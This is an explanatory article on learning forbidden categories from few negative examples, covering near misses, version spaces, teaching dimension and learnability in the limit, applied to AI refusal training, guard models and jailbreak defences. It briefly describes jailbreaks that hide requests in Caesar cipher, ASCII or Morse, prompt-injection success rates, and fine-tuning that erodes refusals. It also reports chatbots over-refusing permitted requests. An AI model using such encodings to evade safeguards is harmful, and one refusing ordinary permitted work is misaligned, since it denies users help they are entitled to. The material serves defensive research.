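# Learning a forbidden category from a handful of negative examples

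## What does it mean to learn a category from examples of what to avoid?

In machine learning, learning a forbidden category from examples means learning to avoid a whole class of cases from a few labelled members of it. The system also receives many examples of acceptable cases, while the few bad ones show something it must not do or let through. The problem arises for spam filters whenever a new scam appears, for chatbots that must decline dangerous requests, and for software that moderates posts on social networks. Success depends on how the system handles unlabelled cases, some of which look quite unlike anything in the training set.

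The forbidden examples are few because somebody has to find them first, often after they have done damage. No known defence stops every *jailbreak* (a prompt built to get harmful answers out of a model trained not to give them), so in *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ask whether a developer who has seen a handful of successful attacks can quickly block the whole class. They test the defended system on new attacks that use a strategy it has seen, attacks that use an altered version of that strategy, and harmless queries from ordinary users, which it should still answer.

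A handful of forbidden examples fits many categories, including one that contains every query. Only the harmless queries, which serve as examples of what is permitted, rule that category out.

### Getting into someone else's account

Suppose the forbidden category is help with getting into someone else's account without their consent. The developer has three forbidden examples, and all three happen to be requests for ways to guess a former partner's email password. The rules "refuse anything about passwords" and "refuse anything about a former partner" both fit these examples perfectly.

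The real category has two conditions, and a request can escape it by failing either one. A woman locked out of her own email wants much the same technical help as an intruder, but the account is hers. A man whose grandmother has asked him to reset her password wants to get into an account that isn't his, but he has her consent. Both requests are *permitted near misses*, allowed items that closely resemble forbidden ones. (The computer scientist Patrick Winston introduced the term "near miss" in the 1970s, for an item that falls outside a category because of one difference that matters.)

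Developers test for this sort of difference. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document released with the model, Anthropic describes giving its coding agent 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones. The malicious requests include software for monitoring a person without consent, and the permitted ones include testing a website for vulnerabilities, even though an attacker would start the same way.

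The wording of a request often does not show consent or ownership, and an intruder can lie about both. A learner that sees only the text therefore cannot learn the whole category, however many examples it gets.

### Which examples are the negative ones?

In machine learning, a positive example belongs to the category the system is learning, and a negative example falls outside it. The request to guess a former partner's password is therefore a negative example if the system is learning what is allowed, but a positive one if it is learning what is forbidden. In the second case, the useful negatives are permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones, like the grandmother's password reset.

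People who build filters nearly always do it the second way. Google's machine-learning course, for example, treats spam as the positive class and legitimate email as the negative one. This is why a permitted item that a filter blocks is called a "false positive". Constantin (2026) uses the term this way in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reporting that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work that could be used for good or harm in areas such as virology and toxicology.

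The ambiguity causes problems when people apply advice from one field to another. For someone modelling allowed behaviour, "find harder negatives" means collecting break-in requests that look innocent, but for someone building a break-in detector, it means collecting innocent requests that look like break-ins. The terms "forbidden example" and "permitted example" avoid this confusion. Here, "negative example" without a qualifier means a forbidden one.

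### Models, refusals and guards

A *pretrained language model* is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. That writing includes plenty of material about passwords, fraud and other people's property, but the prediction objective did not mark break-in requests as something to decline. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

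*Refusal training* is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline requests in a forbidden category. The training set in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the usual ingredients: 5,000 harmful prompts answered with refusals, and 4,500 ordinary prompts and 200 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, all answered helpfully. This is far more than a handful of harmful examples, and the harmless prompts that resemble them make up only about 4% of the prompts answered helpfully.

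Models can easily learn how to refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no reasons, and 72% of them were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Newer models vary their wording more and explain their refusals, but the hard part for all of these models is knowing when to refuse.

A *guard model* is a separate classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs. For the strongest defence they tested, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a guard model that reads each incoming prompt, and they left the chatbot unchanged.

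Companies combine the two. OpenAI says it combines refusals trained into the model with separate safety classifiers. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. A safety score therefore means little unless the reader knows which layers were switched on. OpenAI switched off its production safeguards for the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to measure the model alone.

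### How far the lesson has to reach

A learner given the three earlier requests about guessing a former partner's email password should at least recognize the same request in new wording, such as "What would my ex-wife have picked as her login?" A learner that can't do this has memorized phrases.

A new variant changes something about the method, so the person now wants to reset the password by working out the answers to the security questions. Peng and colleagues altered their attacks in the same way. One strategy hides a harmful request in a code. The training attacks used a Caesar cipher or ASCII numbers, and the altered ones used Morse. After one observed example of each strategy, their best defence cut the success rate of attacks by a factor of more than 240 when the strategy was the same, and by a factor of more than 15 when it was an unseen variant. The second reduction is still large,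 but no one could have predicted it from the first.

A new *kind* is a different sub-category. For example, someone asks how to persuade a phone company to move another person's number to a new SIM card, so that the login codes arrive on the wrong phone. This request involves no password guessing and perhaps no former partner. It belongs with the three examples because it fits the definition of the category, which the learner never saw.

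The line between a variant and a new kind is partly a matter of taste, since it depends on how finely one divides the category. But an experimenter can make sure that a supposedly unseen kind is absent from the training set. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes how to do this. A judge model tags every harmful request with all the categories it fits, and the researchers keep those that belong to one category and not to a second. They check by hand that nothing from the second category remains. Then they test on the second category, after removing any test item that also belongs to the first. The experiments delete parts of a model and do no refusal training, but the same precaution applies. Without these steps, a few fraud requests left among the malware examples can make a model appear to generalize from malware to fraud.

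In each of OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests of Astra, half the prompts came from an attacker model that had produced none of the training data. These tests are good evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar styles of attack, but they don't show how it would treat an unfamiliar kind of harm.

### Measuring coverage and its cost

*Coverage* is the share of forbidden items that a system catches or refuses. It needs separate figures for seen and unseen kinds, because a high average can hide a kind that gets through every time. *Over-blocking*, usually called *over-refusal* for chatbots, is the share of permitted items that the system wrongly blocks or refuses. Neither number means much alone. Suppose, for example, that a test set for account access has 100 forbidden requests, 900 ordinary permitted ones and 100 permitted near misses.

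| System | Forbidden, blocked (of 100) | Ordinary permitted, blocked (of 900) | Near misses, blocked (of 100) | Coverage | Over-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 100 | 900 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks any mention of a password or login | 90 | 40 | 100 | 90% | 14% |
| Goes by ownership and consent | 90 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 1.5% |
| Blocks nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The system that blocks everything has perfect coverage but is useless. The keyword filter's failure is more instructive. Removing the near misses from the test set lowers its measured over-blocking from 14% to 4.4%, but the filter still blocks everyone who is locked out of their own account.

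Published figures vary in the same way. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a jailbreak defence trained only on plainly worded harmful requests. It rejected 96.44% of attacks and passed 98.52% of benign requests, but its over-refusal rate was 10.32%. The last two figures both cover requests that deserve an answer, so they must come from different sets of requests, the second presumably made up of harmless requests that look harmful.

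Even a 1.5% false positive rate can be high when forbidden requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is forbidden, then out of a million requests, the system that goes by ownership and consent catches 900 break-in attempts and blocks roughly 15,000 legitimate requests.

Coverage and over-blocking often rise together. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, as a coding agent, refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. A learner that gets better at distinguishing forbidden requests from permitted ones can reduce over-blocking without losing coverage, rather than just trading one error for the other. On the 61 malicious and 61 permitted coding requests, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 both refused 90.7% of the malicious ones, but Sonnet 5 helped with 96.9% of the permitted ones and Mythos 5 with 99.0%.

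Someone also has to decide which responses fall in the forbidden category. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose for a drug, then gave specific details on how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and flagged many such responses as failures, though many of them discouraged drug use.

*Attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that still get a harmful answer. If every request that gets past the defences receives such an answer, the rate is 100% minus coverage. In practice, a judge must decide whether each answer is harmful, and the judge may be a person, another model or a crude keyword search. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of these rates don't support their conclusions. They say two rates are comparable only if both estimate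 the same kind of quantity and do so accurately.

A difference in the number of attempts can make two attack success rates impossible to compare, because the term can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one does. Anthropic reports a test of Fable 5.1 against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Without the extra detectors that Anthropic adds in its products, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and with 200 attempts at each scenario, at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

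Many classifiers output a score, and the developer then picks a threshold above which the system blocks. *AUC* (area under the curve) measures the quality of the scores before anyone picks a threshold. Google describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive item, here a forbidden one, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a guard gives two forbidden requests scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three permitted requests 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The forbidden request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Giving every request the same score also gives 0.5, because ties count half, so a guard can't get a high AUC by blocking everything.

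A different weakness of AUC is that it averages over all thresholds, including ones no company would use because they would block half of all harmless traffic. A fairer comparison sets each system's threshold so that all of them wrongly block the same share of harmless requests, and then compares coverage. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) makes such a comparison for detectors that read a model's internal activity, built from about 100 harmful requests the model had refused and 100 harmless ones it had answered. At a matched false-alarm rate, the detectors added nothing to what the model's own behaviour already revealed.

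### Installing an avoidance and recovering one

Most chatbots go through refusal training before release. Later fine-tuning can undo some of it, possibly with very few examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) uses just ten harmful examples to stress-test a model's refusals. *Recovering* an avoidance means restoring one that later training has damaged, while *installing* one means teaching an avoidance the model never had.

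Learning a category for the first time and recovering one learned earlier can require very different numbers of examples. Recovery has sometimes taken a single example, but this is less impressive as generalization than it seems, because the original training included thousands of refusals and much of their effect probably survives in the weights.

Installing a forbidden category doesn't have to mean starting from nothing. A pretrained model that has never refused anything may already represent the difference between one's own account and somebody else's, because that difference appears throughout ordinary writing. The forbidden examples then only need to indicate which of the model's existing categories is off limits. A small classifier with random starting weights has no such category and must build it from its examples. Three requests about a former partner's password might therefore be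 enough for the language model but would be far too few for the small classifier.

Even the result from one example per strategy in *Rapid Response* depends on a good deal of earlier learning. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, which Meta had already trained to recognize harmful content. Another language model then wrote 1,000 imitation attacks for each strategy, and the guard trained on those as well. "One example" therefore counts only the attacks a developer has to observe for each strategy.

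## What does one well-chosen near miss teach?

A program with far less prior knowledge than Llama Guard 2 can also learn from single examples if a teacher picks them well. Winston (1970) built such a program for his PhD thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. It learned to recognize simple structures, such as an arch, built from children's blocks, using a handful of labelled scenes.

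### Teaching the arch

An arch here is two standing blocks with a third lying across them. The program first turns each scene into a network, with nodes for blocks and links for relations such as "supports" or "touches". The network leaves out details like marks on a block's surface. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) describe a lesson of four scenes.

1. The teacher shows an arch and names it. The program stores the network as its first model of an arch.
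2. The teacher pushes the two uprights together. The program compares the new network with the structures in its memory, which include tables and towers, and the arch is the closest match. It lines up the blocks in the two networks and records how they differ: the uprights now touch. The teacher says that this is not an arch, so the program adds a "rejection pointer" to its model, meaning that the uprights must not touch.
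3. The uprights no longer support the top block. This is not an arch either, and the program adds an "enforcement pointer", meaning that they must support it.
4. A wedge replaces the brick on top, and the teacher says that this is still an arch. The smallest class in the program's memory that contains both bricks and wedges is "prism", so the top may now be any prism.

Scenes 2 and 3 are near misses. A relation that appears only in the near miss becomes forbidden, and one that appears only in the model becomes required. Both changes narrow the category, while the wedge example widens it. In *Lecture 15* of his 2010 MIT course, Winston made it a general rule that positive examples always widen the category and near misses always narrow it.

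In a safety filter, the forbidden category takes the place of the arch. Forbidden requests widen it, and permitted near misses narrow it.

### Why a single difference?

Suppose the teacher's first counterexample were a heap of blocks in which no block supported another and every block touched its neighbours. The program couldn't tell which feature disqualified the heap. Porter (1983) points out in *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning* that even if the program picks the right feature, its hierarchy of classes may offer several ways to narrow it.

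Positive examples are much easier to interpret. A second arch may differ from the first in ten ways, but it is still an arch, so none of those differences can disqualify it.

Searching through the possible explanations of a negative example can take a long time. *Efficient Specialization of Relational Concepts* (VanLehn, 1989) describes Sierra, a program that learned procedures from examples. When one of its concepts wrongly matched a negative example, Sierra had between 30 and 150 conditions it could add, alone or in combination, to exclude the example. A simple search often took 30 hours or more to handle a few negative examples. A better algorithm cut this to a minute or two, but it returned every minimal repair without indicating which one the teacher had in mind. If a near miss differs from a positive example in only one way, there is only one repair to make.

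What counts as a single difference depends on how the example is described. In Winston's lecture, the near miss without support lacks two links, one for each upright, and he counts them as one kind of difference that occurs twice. The example would be ambiguous for a program that treated the uprights as unrelated.

### Two bounds instead of one description

Winston's program keeps only one description of the arch and does not check changes against earlier scenes. The same scenes in another order can therefore produce a different concept. Minsky and Papert concede that a bad order could put the program "irreparably off the track".

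Two papers from the same 1977 conference dealt with this by recording what the learner still doesn't know. *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task*, by Young, Plotkin and Linz, replaces the single description with two bounds. The lower bound covers everything the examples so far show to be in the category, and the upper bound limits how general the category can still be. Examples move only the lower bound, and non-examples move only the upper one.

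*The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program* (Bundy, 1981) illustrates this with contact between two blocks. In its tree of relations, blocks are either separate or touching, and touching blocks either "marry" or "abut". Suppose the blocks marry in the only arch shown so far. The lower bound is then "marry", and the upper bound is the top of the tree, which allows any relation. The teacher then presents a structure in which the blocks abut, which falls in the grey area between the bounds. If it is an arch, the lower bound rises to "touching", the smallest class that includes both relations. If it isn't, the upper bound drops to "marry", so the bounds meet and there is nothing left to learn about this relation.

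Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977) describes a learner that tracks the *version space*, the set of all rules that fit the examples so far, by storing only the most specific and most general of them. An ambiguous negative example may leave several equally general rules, and Mitchell's method keeps them all, so it never has to retract a guess.

The method of Young and colleagues keeps track of less, with only two pointers for each feature, but it sometimes has to guess and then back up. Bundy's manual warns that if the evidence looks contradictory, the program will try to back up and then "collapse in a heap". Still, Young and colleagues proved that the order of the examples doesn't affect the final result, and that the program never needs to back up if all the examples come before the non-examples.

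### Four examples and a million rules

A developer of the account-access filter might describe each request by 20 yes/no features. Only three matter: the person wants to get into an account, the account belongs to someone else, and nobody has given permission. The other 17 include whether the request mentions a former partner, an email account or guessing a password.

A candidate rule lists some of the features and forbids every request that has all the features it lists. To keep the arithmetic simple, no rule can require a feature to be absent. Each of the 20 features is either in the rule or out of it, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, candidate rules.

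The first forbidden request has the three relevant features and none of the other 17. Any rule that requires one of the 17 would wrongly permit this request, so only the 2^3 = 8 rules built from the three relevant features remain possible. Three permitted near misses then rule out all but the correct one.

| Request | Wants to get into an account | Someone else's account | Nobody has given permission | Label | Rules left |
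|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get into a stranger's account | yes | yes | yes | forbidden | 8 |
| Reset a grandmother's password at her request | yes | yes | no | permitted | 4 |
| Get back into one's own account | yes | no | yes | permitted | 2 |
| Report a stranger's account for spam | no | yes | yes | permitted | 1 |

The grandmother's reset eliminates the four rules that leave out permission, because each of them would block it. In the next row, the owner needs no permission and nobody has given any, so only ownership differs from the forbidden request.

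Without the near misses, the learner could not narrow the possibilities to fewer than eight rules, however many forbidden examples it saw. Every forbidden request has all three relevant features, so none can contradict a rule that names only those features. One of the eight rules names no features, so it forbids everything.

Permitted requests that are less similar to forbidden ones eliminate fewer rules. A question about the weather has none of the three features, so it eliminates only "forbid everything" and leaves seven possible rules.

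The first example in the table is unusually clean. The three earlier requests, all about guessing a former partner's email password, share three irrelevant features as well as the three relevant ones. If they share no others, 2^6 = 64 rules fit them, and a hundred more requests with the same six features would rule out none of those rules.

For this learner, the grandmother's reset is too different from the forbidden case to be a near miss. Even if it concerns her email, it differs in three ways: she has given permission, she isn't a former partner, and nobody is guessing the password. It therefore eliminates only 8 of the 64 rules. A true near miss would be a man whose former partner has forgotten her email password and asks him to help guess it. That case differs only in permission, so it eliminates 32 rules.

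A different kind of forbidden request also helps a great deal. Suppose someone wants to move a stranger's phone number to a new SIM card to get into the stranger's bank account. This request has none of the three irrelevant features that the others shared, so it cuts the 64 rules to 8. The grandmother's reset then eliminates half of those, as it does in the table, leaving four. The same four remain if the two requests are swapped, but when the SIM-card request comes first, it is immediately clear why the grandmother's reset is acceptable.

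Four examples are enough only because the teacher already knows the answer. A learner that had to compose its own requests and ask for a label on each would need 20 questions in the worst case, because no question is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining rules. Twenty are also enough, because the learner can start with a request that has all 20 features, which every rule forbids, and remove each feature in turn to see whether the label changes. A learner that has to take requests as they arrive usually needs even more labeled examples, and learning theory puts bounds on how many.

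### Finding near misses without a teacher

The same operations can work on labelled examples that nobody has arranged. In his lecture, Winston describes a program by Ryszard Michalski that starts from the description of one positive example. It loosens and tightens this description until it covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. There are far too many possible changes to try them all, so the program keeps only a few promising descriptions at each step. Michalski used it on soybean diseases, and Winston says its descriptions turned out better than those in the plant pathology books.

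A learner can also search its own memory for near misses. McLure, Friedman and Forbus, in *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses* (2010), built a system that does this by analogy. When it receives an example, it retrieves the most similar stored example with the opposite label. If the two are similar enough, it lines up their parts to find the differences. Anything found only in the positive example becomes a possible requirement, and anything found only in the negative one becomes a possible ground for exclusion.

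The test used 44 sketches of arches, bridges, triangles, squares and the bones of arms and legs. Sixteen of the sketches were "false" arches, triangles and squares that closely resembled the real ones. In each of four rounds, the system learned from 33 sketches and classified the other 11. It got 79% right using similarity alone and 86% with near misses.

That is a net gain of only three sketches, which doesn't prove much, but the mix of errors changed more. False positives fell from eight to two, while false negatives rose from one to four. In a filter for forbidden items, the same change would mean blocking far fewer allowed items but missing more forbidden ones.

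The extra false negatives came from conditions that were too strict. The system initially treats every difference in a near miss as relevant. In one comparison, the real arch had a wedge on top and the false one had a block, so the system added the condition that arches need wedges. It dropped this condition only after merging that arch with another real arch that had a block on top. Near misses that nobody designed often contain accidental differences like this, and removing the resulting conditions takes more positive examples.

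### How people teach and learn with negative examples

People teaching a rule produce near misses without being told to. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked workers on an online task marketplace to teach four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits" or "enclosed in square brackets". The 39 teachers whose data they kept could give as many examples as they liked, and each set contained between 1 and 13. Overall, the teachers used about as many negative examples as positive ones.

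The negative examples tended to be close to the boundary. Many were positive examples with a small edit, such as 1234 after 12345. When Ouyang and Frank grouped strings within two edits of each other, they found an average of 3.27 groups per set, against about five expected by chance. The first string in a group was positive in 102 cases and negative in 28. So the teachers usually gave a positive example first and then changed it slightly to make a negative one, much as Winston did.

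A learner gains more from such examples if it assumes that somebody chose them to be helpful. Ouyang and Frank built a learner that weighs each rule as follows:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(a helpful teacher would choose these examples | rule)

An ordinary learner replaces the last factor with a measure of how well the rule fits the labels. On the human teachers' examples, the learner that assumed a helpful teacher generally did better. In one setting its accuracy was 0.8, against 0.25 for the ordinary learner. The test was easy, with only three candidate rules each time, but people show a similar effect. In an earlier experiment that Ouyang and Frank describe, learners had to infer a rectangle's edges from well-chosen points, and they did worse if told the points were random.

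People who assume that a helpful communicator chose the examples may also widen a category after a negative example. In a version space, a negative example moves only the upper bound, so it never adds to the items that certainly belong. But Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015), in *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, found across three experiments that adding a negative observation from a different category could make people more willing to extend a property to new cases. This happened when people believed that a helpful communicator had selected the facts, but not when they thought the observations were a random sample.

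This makes sense as a reading of the speaker's intentions. If someone says that robins have a certain bone and donkeys don't, a listener may suppose that the speaker picked donkeys to show where the property stops, and that all birds have the bone. A human moderator who sees the grandmother's reset next to a break-in might likewise decide that permission matters and the method doesn't, and so be more willing to block a SIM-card request.

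Children can learn from negative examples from an early age. *Negative evidence and inductive generalisation* (2007) reports that adding a negative example to a positive one helped preschoolers, older children and adults generalize. De Carvalho and Dautriche (2025) found that even toddlers can learn from negative evidence, in *20-month-olds can use negative evidence while learning word meanings*.

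### Wrong labels, missing features and unhelpful teachers

A single wrong label can lead the learner to the wrong rule. Suppose the developer mistakenly labels the grandmother's reset "forbidden" and gets the other three labels in the table right. The learner then treats permission as irrelevant and adopts the rule "forbid getting into anyone else's account". This rule fits all four labels, so nothing signals an error, and the filter blocks every grandchild who has been asked to help.

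Ouyang and Frank's teachers mislabelled 6.6% of their examples. At that rate, if errors are independent, about 24% of four-example lessons would contain at least one mistake. Ouyang and Frank suspect that mistakes are especially harmful to learners that trust their teacher. More examples would help, because a correctly labelled request of the same sort as the mislabelled one would leave no rule that fits every example. Porter describes a later version of Mitchell's method that handles this by also tracking rules that fit all but one example, all but two, and so on.

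The learner's vocabulary matters just as much. In another of Winston's lessons, which Minsky and Papert recount, the program had learned about columns of three blocks when the teacher showed it a column of four. Its only class containing both three and four was "integer", so it generalized to columns with any number of blocks. That is sensible for columns, but after seeing a stool with three legs and another with four, the program would also have allowed stools any number of legs. Similarly, a filter would block too much if its only class containing both email and bank accounts was "anything online".

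If none of the 20 features recorded permission, the break-in and the grandmother's reset would have identical descriptions but opposite labels, so no rule could fit both.

The worked example also assumes that one list of conditions defines the whole category. Harmful content in general doesn't fit that assumption, since malware and hate speech share hardly any conditions. McLure and colleagues' system can handle such a category by splitting it into groups of similar examples, each with its own conditions. But each group then needs its own near misses, and the system has no conditions for kinds of examples it hasn't been shown.

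The forbidden examples for a safety filter often come from attackers, who have no reason to make them instructive. The developer can still choose the permitted examples, and can edit a successful attack until it is just barely harmless. This produces a near miss like those made by the teachers in Ouyang and Frank's study. A language model has no list of 20 named features, so the developer would need to run an experiment to find out whether an edit that changes one fact for a human reader also isolates one difference for the model.

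## How many examples does learning theory require?

A teacher who knows the account-access rule can teach it with four requests. A developer who doesn't know the rule might instead label random requests from the filter's traffic and adopt any rule that fits the labels. That rule may be wrong about some requests, so the developer needs to know how many labels are enough to make a badly wrong rule unlikely to fit them all.

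### Random examples

Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, the notes for a Princeton course on machine learning, prove the standard bound:

n ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here n is the number of labelled examples, |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the largest share of future requests that the chosen rule may get wrong, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The 20 yes/no features give 2^20 candidate rules. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the bound is 20 × (13.86 + 3.00), or about 337.2, so the developer needs 338 labelled examples.

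Lecture notes from the University of Illinois sketch the proof. Call a rule bad if it gets more than 5% of requests wrong. A bad rule has less than a 95% chance of being right about any one random request, so its chance of fitting all 338 labels is below 0.95^338, or about 3 in 100 million. At most about a million rules are bad, so the chance that even one of them fits every label is at most about 3%. (The formula uses a slightly cruder approximation, which is why this comes out below 5%.)

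Adding a 21st feature would double the number of rules but require only 14 more examples. Cutting δ to 0.001 for greater confidence also adds relatively few, bringing the total to 416. Greater accuracy requires many more examples, with the total rising to 1,686 if ε is cut to 0.01 instead.

These figures are small only because every candidate rule is a plain list of required features. If the developer allowed any rule at all, each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of features could be forbidden or permitted independently of the rest. There would be 2^1,048,576 rules, and the bound would be about 14.5 million examples, roughly 14 times the number of combinations. The developer could then infer nothing about one combination from the labels on others. The assumption that the category has a simple form is knowledge the developer has before labelling anything.

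A 5% error rate is also a poor target when forbidden requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is forbidden, a rule that blocks almost nothing is right 99.9% of the time. To guarantee with this formula that the rule catches 95% of forbidden requests, the developer would have to set ε to 0.00005 and label about 337,000 random requests, of which only about 337 would be forbidden.

### What a teacher adds

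In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) study the opposite extreme, in which a helpful teacher picks every example. A *teaching sequence* for a rule is a set of labelled examples that no other candidate rule fits. The *teaching dimension* of a collection of rules is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the hardest rule to teach.

For rules that list required features, they proved that teaching a rule with r relevant features out of n takes min(r + 1, n) examples. With three relevant features out of 20, the minimum is four, so the account-access lesson, which uses one forbidden request and three near misses, is as short as possible.

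Two permitted requests would not be enough, no matter which two the teacher picked. The learner could take one relevant feature that the first request lacks and one that the second lacks, and forbid everything that has both. This rule would fit every label but leave out at least one of the three conditions.

The gap between 4 and 338 arises mostly because the teacher knows the answer. Random requests tend to rule out only possibilities that earlier ones have already ruled out, as a second question about the weather would.

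The figure of 338 also has to hold for any mix of traffic, including mixes that reveal little about the rule. If each feature appeared in half of all requests, independently of the others, about 72 random requests would usually be enough to identify the exact rule. One request in eight would be forbidden, and the nine forbidden requests expected among them would have a 97% chance of ruling out all 17 irrelevant features. Real traffic is less informative, since every break-in request in it might mention a former partner. The bound would still hold, but only because a learner that wrongly treated that detail as essential would rarely make a mistake on such traffic.

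Teaching can also take more examples than random sampling. Suppose there are 1,000 possible requests and at most one is forbidden. If one is forbidden, the teacher only has to show that one. But to teach that nothing is forbidden, the teacher must show all 1,000, because each permitted example rules out just one alternative. Goldman and Kearns use a collection like this to show how large the teaching dimension can get. Random sampling needs only 199 examples for the usual 5% guarantee, which tolerates a mistake about a single request. Likewise, a safety team can't use harmless examples to prove that no forbidden cases remain until it has checked every case.

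The count of four also assumes that the learner might adopt any rule that fits the examples. Goldman and Kearns compare their measure with an earlier one by Natarajan, for a learner that always picks the narrowest rule that fits. Such a learner would get the account-access rule from the first forbidden request alone, because that request has only the three relevant features. But given the three requests about a former partner's email password, it would treat all six shared features as essential and wrongly let the SIM-card request through.

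### The kind that never turns up

Suppose 1% of forbidden requests belong to a kind that has nothing in common with the rest. A developer who collects 100 forbidden requests at random has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of missing that kind. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer needs 299 requests, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05. The number needed is roughly three divided by the kind's share, so a kind that makes up 0.1% of forbidden requests takes about 3,000.

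Covering several rare kinds of request takes more examples than covering one. If 20 kinds each make up 1% of requests, a sample of 100 will miss about seven of them on average. It takes roughly 600 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing all 20.

A filter that lets seven of these kinds through could catch 93% of forbidden requests, but only if future requests resemble the sample. Attackers have good reason to switch to the kinds that get through, so a kind that made up 1% of the sample can soon make up most of the attacks.

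The figure of 299 is for seeing a single example of a kind. A learner will need more than one if it must learn the kind from scratch, but none if its rule already covers the kind, as the account-access rule covers the SIM-card request.

### Learning with unlimited examples

These counts all depend on a finite list of rules or on random sampling. An older line of research, which Mark Gold began in 1967, drops both assumptions and examines whether a learner with unlimited examples would ever reach the right answer. In his setting, a "language" is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the requests that a chatbot is allowed to answer.

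*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes the setting as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language from a possibly infinite list and shows the learner that language's strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses the language. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if its guesses are all correct from some point on, although nobody tells it when it has reached that point.

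The learner sees only positive examples, which are members of the language. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) compares this to a child who hears many valid sentences and few invalid ones.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidate languages, all strings and all strings of even length. The learner can guess "even length" until an odd-length string appears and then switch. This works in the limit, but no fixed number of examples is enough, because the adversary can hold back the odd-length strings for as long as it likes. If the learner started by guessing "all strings" and the true language was the even-length strings, no example would ever contradict its guess.

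Gold proved that for many lists, no method of guessing works. In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success. Each language on the list must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its members that no smaller language on the list also contains. A list fails this condition if it consists of the set of all integers and, for every whole number s, the set of integers from −s upwards. Any finite set of integers has a smallest member, so one of the smaller sets on the list also contains it. The set of all integers therefore has no tell-tale, and no learner can identify every language on this list. Few interesting collections meet Angluin's condition. Even the regular languages, the patterns that the simplest kind of abstract machine can recognize, do not.

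A filter that learns only from forbidden examples has the same trouble, because they can't correct a rule that is too broad.

If the adversary shows every possible string and says whether it belongs, the learner can identify any language on any countable list. This result is Gold's, and Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*. The learner always guesses the first language on the list that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong language ahead of the right one disagrees with it about some string, and the learner rules out that wrong language when it sees the string's label.

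Li and colleagues study a weaker signal, in which the learner sees pairs of items with different labels but is never told which item has which label. For example, a moderator might report that a break-in and the grandmother's reset deserve different treatment without saying which one to block. When all the data are correct, learners can identify fewer collections from such pairs than from positive examples.

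Mistakes in the data can reverse this. Suppose everything is permitted except one unknown item. If a stream of permitted examples may contain one mistake, an adversary can list every item, and the learner will never find the forbidden one. If the learner instead sees pairs, every correct pair must contain the forbidden item, so the learner can find it despite any finite number of wrong pairs that leave it out.

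### Detecting errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply Gold's setting to hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce. The target language is the set of all true statements. A detector sees true statements one at a time and can check, for any statement, whether the model would produce it. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement.

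They proved that this is possible for exactly those collections that a learner can identify from positive examples. One direction is straightforward, because a detector that has identified the true statements can check the model's output for anything outside them.

For the other direction, suppose a learner has a working detector. The learner can run it on each candidate language as though that language were a model's output. The detector eventually flags any candidate that contains false statements, including every candidate that is too large. The examples rule out any candidate that omits a true statement, so only the correct language remains.

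If every statement eventually appears with a true-or-false label, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that negative examples are essential, which they see as theoretical support for training models with human feedback.

The proof supports a narrower claim, because the detector only checks whether the model would produce each statement labelled false. It ignores the true statements and does not generalize, so it catches a model only after somebody has labelled one of that model's own errors. The guarantee therefore depends on a label for every false statement, which no amount of human feedback will provide. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples reliable detection needs.

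### Examples of both the desired and the harmful

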